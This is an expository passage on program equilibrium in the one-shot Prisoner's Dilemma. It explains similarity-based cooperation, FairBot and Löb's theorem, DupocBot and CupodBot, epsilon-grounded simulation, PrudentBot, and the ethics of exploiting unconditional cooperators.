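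This result depends on the payoffs. With *G* = 3, the payoffs match those used here, except that defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. The table shows what player 1 gets in each case if ε is 1 and player 2's threshold is 1.

| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Payoff if exploiting earns 4 | Payoff if exploiting earns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
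| 3/4 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 3.125 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

With the higher reward, player 1 gains by being slightly less cooperative than player 2, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium under this kind of noise, but partial cooperation still is. If both players cooperate with probability *c*, slightly lowering one player's threshold benefits that player only if *c* is above two thirds. When *c* is two thirds, each player's average payoff is about 2.56.

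The number must also reflect the policies themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their model with one in which each program displays a tag unrelated to its policy. A defector can display any tag, so both players defect in every two-player equilibrium. They also find that cooperation is harder to sustain if players can sometimes tamper with the number to make themselves look identical to their opponents.

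### Training networks to cooperate with similar ones

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They built a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a function that takes ten numbers as input and outputs three. One function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, but players can also choose other functions, including ones between these two. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection −5. Each network receives a noisy measure of how far its outputs are from the other network's.

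The researchers trained the two networks in turns, each time adjusting one to score better against the other. Starting from random networks, all 26 runs ended roughly in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Conditional cooperation improves a network's score only against an opponent that already responds to similarity. A random network doesn't, so training didn't push either network toward conditional cooperation.

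The researchers then added a pretraining stage, in which each network separately learned to score well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. After pretraining, the researchers trained the networks against each other, and 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

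To check whether these were equilibria, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one of the successful runs, none of the changes improved a network's payoff. This rules out most easy improvements, although a very different network might still do better.

The cooperation was also fragile because networks that cooperated almost fully after pretraining soon unlearned part of this behavior when they trained against each other. Another method, LOLA, in which each network accounts for how its opponent will learn, sometimes produced cooperation without pretraining, but the same settings could succeed or fail depending on the random starting point.

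Pretraining is also easier than the real problem, because a random network looks nothing like a copy, whereas a real opponent might be a trained network that resembles a cooperative one but still defects. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that networks pretrained this way may cooperate with opponents too different from them, which leaves those opponents with too little reason to cooperate.

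## Programs that predict the opponent before cooperating

CliqueBot defects against every program it doesn't recognise, including programs that would have cooperated with it. A program could avoid this by working out what its opponent is going to do. The obvious way is to run the opponent and copy it:

```
input: the opponent's source code X
run X with my own source code as its input
return the action that X returns
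```

A program that simulates its opponent, and cooperates only if the opponent would, cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, no matter how their designers wrote them. But two copies of this program would simulate each other forever, which Barasz and colleagues call an infinite regress.

A time limit alone doesn't help. Suppose the program stops simulating its opponent after a million steps and plays a default action. Two copies will both play the default, because a simulated copy can't finish its own million-step simulation in the time it has. The copies will therefore defect against each other if the default is to defect. If it is to cooperate, they will cooperate, but anyone can exploit them with a program that counts to a million and then defects.

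One solution is to prove what the opponent will do instead of simulating it. Another is to simulate the opponent but stop the simulation at a random point.

### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it:

```
input: the opponent's source code X
if Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with me
    return cooperate
else
    return defect
```

Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so the axioms can also be used to prove statements about what programs do. FairBot refers to its own code in the same way as CliqueBot does. This idealised version has unlimited time to search for proofs, so it isn't yet a program anyone could run.

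FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot because both defect against it, so it cannot prove that they will cooperate.

The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible, as when two people each say "I'll cooperate if you will", and neither program has an instruction that lets it go first.

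Most people therefore expect the two programs to defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question without hints all got it wrong at first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 graduate students and faculty members, who had five minutes to discuss the question in small groups. About 95% predicted defection.

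The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ *P* for "Peano Arithmetic proves *P*", and □*P* for the arithmetical sentence stating that a proof of *P* exists. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*.

In words, if the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself.

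This is surprising because the condition looks harmless. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose Peano Arithmetic could prove that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic could then also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove such a claim about a statement only if it can also prove the statement.

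The proof of the theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself. Ψ is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then *P*".

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the equivalent sentence "if Ψ is provable, then *P*" is provable too.
2. If Ψ has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove "Ψ is provable". Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of *P*. So if Ψ is provable, *P* is provable.
3. By assumption, if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. So if Ψ is provable, then *P* is true.
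4. Step 3 is exactly what Ψ states, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ is provable, step 3 gives *P*.

Peano Arithmetic can carry out all of these steps itself, and none of them requires an infinite chain of proofs about proofs.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two identical FairBots must make the same move, so their cooperation could look like a side effect of being copies. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a proof for two FairBots with different code. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

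1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, so □*A* → *B*. FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, so □*B* → *A*. Peano Arithmetic can prove both by inspecting the code.
2. It follows that if *A* and *B* are both provable, then both are true: (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each: □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
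5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" as the statement *P*. So Peano Arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. Nobody can prove that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would guarantee its truth, but the equivalent claim about the FairBots' cooperation is easy to prove, because finding a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate.

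The argument uses only what the programs do when they find a proof, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough for the five steps.

### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. If its proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot never gets 0.

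This also makes two FairBots a program equilibrium. To earn 5 against FairBot, an opponent would have to defect while FairBot cooperates, which can't happen. The most any program can earn against FairBot is therefore 3, and a second FairBot earns that.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than the absence of contradictions. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that uses Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. This system never contradicts itself, and its FairBot still cooperates with FairBots that use better axioms, but this FairBot is easy to exploit. An opponent that cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that 0 = 1, and otherwise defects, will always defect because no such proof exists. The false axiom implies that one does exist, so the FairBot "proves" that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates, and gets 0.

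### A FairBot that can stop searching

No general method can decide whether a statement is provable, so a real program has to limit its search. Critch's version checks every text of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them is a proof that the opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later writers call it DupocBot. It always halts. Opponents can't exploit it, for the same reason that they can't exploit FairBot.

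If the proof-length limit *k* is very small, DupocBot defects against everyone, because even the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is too long. Löb's theorem alone does not show that two DupocBots will cooperate when *k* is larger, because it guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short, and raising *k* also changes the programs that the proof is about.

Critch solved this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖ*P* for "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the budget *k*, such as "two DupocBots with budget *k* cooperate". If the system can prove that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) holds for every *k* above some number, then it can also prove that *p*(*k*) holds for every *k* above some threshold.

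The proof fits within the limit of *k* characters once *k* is large enough, because a single general proof of fixed length covers every large *k*. To apply it to a particular *k*, a program only has to write down that number and add a few steps, and the number of digits in *k* grows much more slowly than *k* itself. The theorem doesn't specify how large *k* must be.

Critch's result also covers programs other than DupocBot. He calls a program "*G*-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *G* is a function that lengthens the program's search when its opponent's code is longer. If *G* grows fast enough, any two such programs cooperate once their search budgets are large enough, even if the budgets differ.

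DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against code too tangled to analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards designers for writing programs whose cooperation is easy to check. However, DupocBot's owner gets 1 in some games where they could have got 3.

The programs can cooperate without being certain of each other's moves. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. When two of these programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, so a *q* of 0.95 gives at least 90%.

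### Searching for a proof of defection instead

The FairBot argument does not depend on the action being cooperation. Critch and colleagues show this with CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent will defect too, so it never exploits anyone and seems friendlier than DupocBot. Two CupodBots with large budgets nevertheless defect against each other. A short proof that both will defect would make both defect, so the limited version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The argument is the same as for two DupocBots, with cooperation and defection swapped.

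Each program therefore brings about whichever outcome it looks for. Critch and colleagues apply this to organisations that are about to open their inner workings to each other. If they cooperate only because they don't know enough to predict defection, greater openness could lead both to predict it and defect. The researchers suggest that such organisations first adopt the opposite policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will. A signed statement that both sides have this policy, with inspection records attached, could then trigger cooperation even if it isn't an enforceable contract.

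### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they would make opposite moves, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it. This argument is incomplete because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. For example, if a proof system represents cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, a statement about one action might have a shorter proof than the same statement about the other.

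Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed this gap by constructing a proof system that treats the actions alike. They added two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so DupocBot's and CupodBot's searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot can't be exploited. So both fail, DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

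This holds for every budget. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. If all budgets are large and equal, CupodBot does no better than DupocBot against any of the four opponents below.

| Payoff to | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against DupocBot | against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a formal proof. Their code runs to about 159,000 lines, most of it written by language-model agents. Readers don't have to trust the agents' proofs, but they do have to check that the ten basic definitions express what the researchers intended. The theorem applies only to the researchers' own proof system. Critch and colleagues had asked about a broader class of systems, some of which may not treat the two actions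 alike.

### Why a failed search is hard to prove

When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program can prove the one it is looking for. Each statement is true only because the other program's search fails, and a proof that a search fails may have to be longer than the search allows.

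Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that searches, with budget *k*, for a proof that it will defect against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. The search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate, and it would have proved something false. So the program defects, and the statement that it will defect is true but has no proof within the budget.

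This leaves some simple matches undecided. CupodTrollBot, another program from the same paper, searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates unless it finds one. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove that the search fails, using a budget no larger than that of the search. Whether it can is related to an open problem about how long such proofs must be, so nobody knows whether DupocBot cooperates and gets 3 or defects and gets 5.

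People also make mistakes when they work out these matches by hand. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and stated that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough budget it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. A proof that the program defects would therefore prove the "if" statement, which would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, this implies that such a proof exists, so the program defects whatever the opponent's code is.

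### Simulating the opponent and stopping at random

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, goes back to running the opponent, and ends the regress with a small chance of cooperating outright. He calls the program ε-grounded FairBot:

```
input: the opponent's source code X
with probability ε
    return cooperate
otherwise
    run X with my own source code as its input
    return the action that X returns
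```

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on. But at each level, the program has a probability ε of cooperating without running anything. Eventually one does, and every program above it in the chain copies its cooperation. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, even if ε is very small.

The chance that a chain has exactly *n* program runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε, so the average length is 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.1, the average is 10 runs, and about one chain in 200 has more than 50.

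Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat because it cooperates at the bottom of the chain, as tit-for-tat does in the first round, and otherwise copies the move it has just observed. He shows that other repeated-game strategies can be turned into single-round programs in the same way, and that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it averages 1 − ε points against DefectBot, which averages 1 + 4ε. When ε is 0.1, the program loses a tenth of a point on average.

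### How small ε has to be

If ε is too large, an opponent can exploit the unconditional cooperation. DefectBot earns 1 + 4ε, which is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most 1/2. Checking DefectBot alone is not enough, though, because an opponent can also defect only some of the time.

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q*. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a fresh run of the opponent, so it cooperates with probability

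*r* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*.

The two final moves are independent, because the simulation uses its own random numbers. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

3*qr* + (1 − *q*)(5*r* + 1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*r* − *q* − *qr*.

If *q* is 1, then *r* is also 1 and the payoff is 3. Substituting for *r* shows how much less than 3 the opponent gets for any other *q*:

(1 − *q*) × [2 − 4ε − (1 − ε)*q*].

A player gains by defecting some of the time if the expression in square brackets is negative. That expression falls as *q* rises, so it is lowest when the player almost always cooperates. As *q* approaches 1, it approaches 1 − 3ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/3. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3.

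The table shows the opponent's average payoff for several values of ε.

| Opponent cooperates | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1/3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1.40 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| half the time | 2.43 | 2.83 | 2.95 | 3.13 |
| 80% of the time | 2.82 | 2.97 | 3.02 | 3.08 |
| always | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With an ε of 0.4, DefectBot earns less than a cooperator, but a program that defects a fifth of the time earns slightly more.

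The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives it as 2/3 because it uses a payoff of 4 rather than 5 for defecting against a cooperator. With a payoff of 4, defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does. The opponent's average payoff then changes at a constant rate as *q* changes, so checking full defection is enough. With a payoff of 5, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but 1 against a defector, which makes occasional defection relatively more attractive.

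### More players and longer memory

With three players, the method may never finish. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow without limit, and the program has only a one in nine chance of finishing.

Each program could instead pick one of the other players at random and simulate only that one. Cooper and colleagues explain why this isn't always enough. Suppose player 1 is supposed to punish defectors and sees player 2 defect in a simulation. Player 2 may have defected first, or may have been punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, so player 1 can't tell whether to punish player 2 or player 3.

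Their solution is to give all programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. Say ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before 0.04, so every program acts as if it were in round 3. To learn what happened in round 1, each program runs all the programs on the sequence starting at 0.04, and for round 2 it runs them on the sequence starting at 0.35. It then chooses its move based on both rounds.

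The simulations always end, because each one starts further along the sequence than the program that launched it. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation. The programs are in effect playing a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and they can remember every previous round instead of only the most recent one.

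Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means any achievable combination in which both players average more than 1. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, qualifies. So does an arrangement in which one player exploits the other half the time and both cooperate otherwise, which gives the exploiter an average of 4 and the other player 1.5. Shared random numbers therefore make many more agreements possible, but the players still have to settle on one.

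The programs must save the result of each simulation and reuse it. Otherwise, each level multiplies the number of simulations by at least the number of players, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs are certain to finish. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so reusing saved results makes the expected time finite, and it grows only as a power of 1/ε.

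Private random numbers would work less well. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 pieces of gold, who get 10 each if all cooperate. If the first pirate defects, he gets 14 unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose his program defects three quarters of the time, based on a random number that the others' programs don't use. When each program draws its own numbers, the other two simulate him separately, so one may see him defect while the other sees him cooperate. They can't reliably coordinate on hiring a lawyer, and he gets more than 10.6 on average. Programs of this type therefore need shared random numbers to sustain full cooperation in the pirates' game. They don't need them in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff, regardless of what the others do.

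### When a proving program meets a simulating one

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If they didn't, designers would again have to agree on a program in advance.

1. If *S* is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then *S* is true, because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or runs FairBot and copies its cooperation.
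3. So if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this by inspecting the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves *S*. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot does too.

FairBot can treat ε-grounded FairBot almost like a copy of itself, because the simulating program does whatever FairBot does.

Oesterheld proves the same for two other proof-based programs. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The other is PrudentBot, which needs a small change because ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these four programs, but any two of them cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium if ε is within the limit for the payoffs and small enough for PrudentBot's test.

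This is good evidence that the programs are robust, since their designers used quite different methods. The result applies to proof searches without a length limit, but Oesterheld expects adding one to make little difference except for PrudentBot.

### What prediction costs

Searching for proofs in alphabetical order is impractically slow, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that their theorems don't depend on the search order. Two DupocBots that start with the proof of their own cooperation would finish in a fraction of a second.

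That works well for opponents whose designers had the same proof in mind. For unfamiliar opponents, the program would have to find a new proof, perhaps with the methods that automated theorem provers use to choose promising steps. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots using such methods could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and leave how much their code could differ as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues' work in Lean doesn't settle this, because they proved what the programs would do instead of running them. They describe the full search as finite but impractical.

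Simulation is much easier to program. With a smaller ε, a simulating program loses less to defectors, but the chains of simulations are longer when two such programs meet.

| ε | Average loss against DefectBot | Average runs per chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

A program that simulates its opponent also has to run the opponent's computation, so if the opponent takes an hour to decide, the simulation usually takes an hour as well. ε-grounded FairBot, for example, has to run DupocBot's entire proof search when the two play each other. Critch and colleagues argue that well-designed proof searches could be faster than mutual simulation, because a single proof can replace a long chain of programs running each other. This is plausible for programs with simple, readable code.

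Proving what an opponent will do is much less plausible when the opponent is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on up to billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. A complete record of the network's calculation would prove what it does with one input, but DupocBot would need a very large budget to cover billions of arithmetic steps. If the network also responds to others' predictions about it, the record would have to include those predictions, and the regress would return. DupocBot would then run out of budget and defect, even if the network would have cooperated.

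An ε-grounded FairBot only has to run the network, so simulation is the more practical method for such opponents. It still needs a complete copy of the network, and the copy must receive the same kind of input as in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues expect that tools for interpreting neural networks' internal calculations could eventually help other agents reason about them, but their own results are for programs only a few lines long.

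## Whether to defect against an unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 3 points. It would have earned 5 by defecting, because CooperateBot always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and designed PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot to earn the extra 2 points but still cooperates with FairBot.

### PrudentBot's two conditions

PrudentBot cooperates only if two searches both succeed:

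```
input: the opponent's source code X
if Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with me
   and Peano Arithmetic + "Peano Arithmetic is consistent"
       proves that X defects against DefectBot
    return cooperate
else
    return defect
```

The first condition is the same as FairBot's, so nobody can exploit PrudentBot. The second screens out opponents that would cooperate even with DefectBot.

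PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts towards a third program, because the opponent's behaviour towards PrudentBot itself doesn't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent looks only at how opponents treat it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot provably cooperates with such an agent in return, just as CooperateBot does, so the agent's searches give the same results for both opponents.

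### Why the second search needs a stronger proof system

FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in Peano Arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. To establish that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. PrudentBot therefore has to prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove this unless it is inconsistent.

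PrudentBot's second search adds the missing statement as an axiom. Barasz and colleagues call the resulting system PA+1. It proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot in three steps:

1. Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, because DefectBot's only instruction is to defect.
2. If Peano Arithmetic also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent.
3. The added axiom says that it is consistent, so FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and defects.

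If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both searches, it would defect against FairBot and a copy of itself, because it couldn't prove that either of them defects against DefectBot.

The second search can safely use an even stronger system, because the first condition is what prevents exploitation. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove, so PrudentBot and this FairBot defect against each other. They would cooperate if PrudentBot's second search used PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Filan remarks that designers of such programs have to coordinate on their proof systems to some extent.

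### How PrudentBot plays

- **DefectBot:** The first search fails because DefectBot doesn't cooperate. Both programs defect.
- **CooperateBot:** The first search succeeds, but the second fails because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects and gets 5.
- **FairBot:** The second search succeeds, and Peano Arithmetic can confirm this by checking the proof that the search found. The first condition is then the only one left, so each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does. By Löb's theorem, both find their proofs and cooperate, as two FairBots do.
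- **A copy of itself:** PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, by the same three steps as for FairBot. The rest of the argument is also the same, and both copies cooperate.

The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

| Payoff to | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
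| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Exploiting CooperateBot is easy, and DefectBot and CliqueBot both do it. PrudentBot is the only program here that exploits CooperateBot and also cooperates with a program other than a copy of itself. No other program scores higher than PrudentBot against any opponent in the table, except CliqueBot, which scores 3 against its own copy.

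### Danielson's reciprocal cooperators

Philosophers argued about the same choice two decades before PrudentBot. David Gauthier defended conditional cooperators, who cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), took up Gauthier's project of showing that morality can be rational, and tested it with programs that could recognise each other's strategies. He found a flaw in Gauthier's rule, because a rational player has no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate regardless. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators cooperate only with players who would not cooperate without getting cooperation in return.

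*Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) explains the difference by listing the four ways an opponent can respond to a move.

| The opponent | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| copies the other's move | cooperates | cooperates |
| does the opposite | defects | defects |
| always defects | defects | defects |

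He compares the unconditional cooperator to a merchant who sells to everyone at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who charges a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reciprocal cooperator's rule also appears in an equilibrium found by Nigel Howard, who is not the Howard of the BASIC program. One player picks one of the four rules in the left column, and the other picks a response to each rule. If the first player picks copying and the second picks reciprocal cooperation, both get 3. The first player would get at most 1 with any other rule, and the second would get 1 by defecting against a copier.

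This equilibrium needs one player of each kind. Philipps points out that two reciprocal cooperators can't safely cooperate first, because each is ready to exploit the other. He suggests a default rule that players with the same strategy cooperate when the strategy doesn't determine their move, and notes that Danielson had proposed something similar. PrudentBot doesn't need a default rule because Löb's theorem determines how it plays against its copy.

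### Starving the defectors

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered with an evolutionary argument, which Philipps summarises. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, whom defectors can easily exploit. Reciprocal cooperators drive out the unconditional cooperators, leaving defectors with nobody to exploit.

The payoffs in the program game support this argument. DefectBots outscore FairBots once CooperateBots outnumber the FairBots. If PrudentBots replace the FairBots, they outscore DefectBots however many CooperateBots there are. Both earn 5 against CooperateBots and 1 against DefectBots, but PrudentBots earn 3 against each other, while DefectBots earn only 1 against PrudentBots.

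This protection may not last. Once the CooperateBots are gone, a FairBot earns the same payoff as a PrudentBot and runs one fewer search, so designers have a reason to switch back to FairBot.

Philipps accepts that the argument is realistic but rejects it as a basis for morality. He borrows Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes starve. Applied to people, the same reasoning would mean expelling asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of targets. He also doubts that exploiting the unwary is always more rational, since bargaining takes time. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he attributes the success of American department stores to fixed low prices that customers could trust without haggling.

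Barasz and colleagues think people object to exploiting CooperateBot because they picture it as a person. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make its host seriously ill, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus takes the role of CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

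The example shows that unconditional cooperation alone doesn't create an obligation to cooperate in return. It is less convincing for software agents, because a naive program usually has an owner who bears the loss. Enough concern for the other side changes the payoffs so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Barasz and colleagues say of people who care about viruses. PrudentBot is designed for cases where the payoffs already include everything the designer cares about.

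### How many opponents are naive

The practical case for exploiting CooperateBot depends on how often a program meets one. Oesterheld told Filan that a program sent out into the world would mostly encounter things that nobody designed strategically, such as a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, and a program has no reason to cooperate with a rock.

Oesterheld also guessed that about 30% of the programs in a tournament fundamentally don't work, for instance because they only check whether the opponent's code contains a particular string. If all of these cooperated unconditionally, PrudentBot would average 0.6 more points per game than FairBot. The real gain would be smaller, since some broken programs defect and others react to irrelevant features of the text. Even so, he advises exploiting naive programs in tournaments wherever possible.

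### When another program checks how CooperateBot fared

Oesterheld argues against defecting because CooperateBot may be part of a strategy. Suppose a player chooses at random from a series of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Level 1 cooperates if and only if its opponent would cooperate with level 0, level 2 cooperates if and only if its opponent would cooperate with level 1, and so on. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot gains 2 points if it meets level 0, but level 1 will defect against it.

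Suppose the player submits CooperateBot with probability 0.2, and each further level is four fifths as likely as the one before.

| Opponent's policy | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperate with every level | 3.00 |
| Defect against CooperateBot only | 2.92 |
| Defect against every level | 1.80 |

The second policy gains 2 points in 20% of games but loses 3 points in the 16% of games against level 1. FairBot follows the first policy and PrudentBot follows the third. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot can't prove that level 1 cooperates, so it defects too. Level 2 responds by defecting against PrudentBot, and so on up the series.

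The series works like tit-for-tat, with levels in place of rounds. If the probabilities fall by a constant factor, cooperating with every level is the best reply as long as CooperateBot's share is at most one third. The same limit applies to ε in ε-grounded FairBot, which has a similar structure.

Any unexploitable program that defects against CooperateBot will get the same poor result as PrudentBot. Level 1 defects against such a program, so the program must defect against level 1 to avoid being exploited, and the same applies at every higher level. If a program defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with some higher level, it gets 0 against the first level it cooperates with.

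Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 2 points against each CooperateBot and loses 2 against each program from a higher level. It therefore earns more only if CooperateBots are more common than programs from all the higher levels combined. Oesterheld wouldn't expect anyone to enter such a series of programs in a tournament. But if he knew that the opponent's author had published on program equilibrium, he would suspect that the author had a reason for entering a CooperateBot.

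A program could act on this by checking whether its opponent's author was thinking strategically, then cooperating or defecting accordingly. Filan objects that designers may write this check differently, so that one program misclassifies another, and that the extra code makes it harder for other programs to prove anything about the program.

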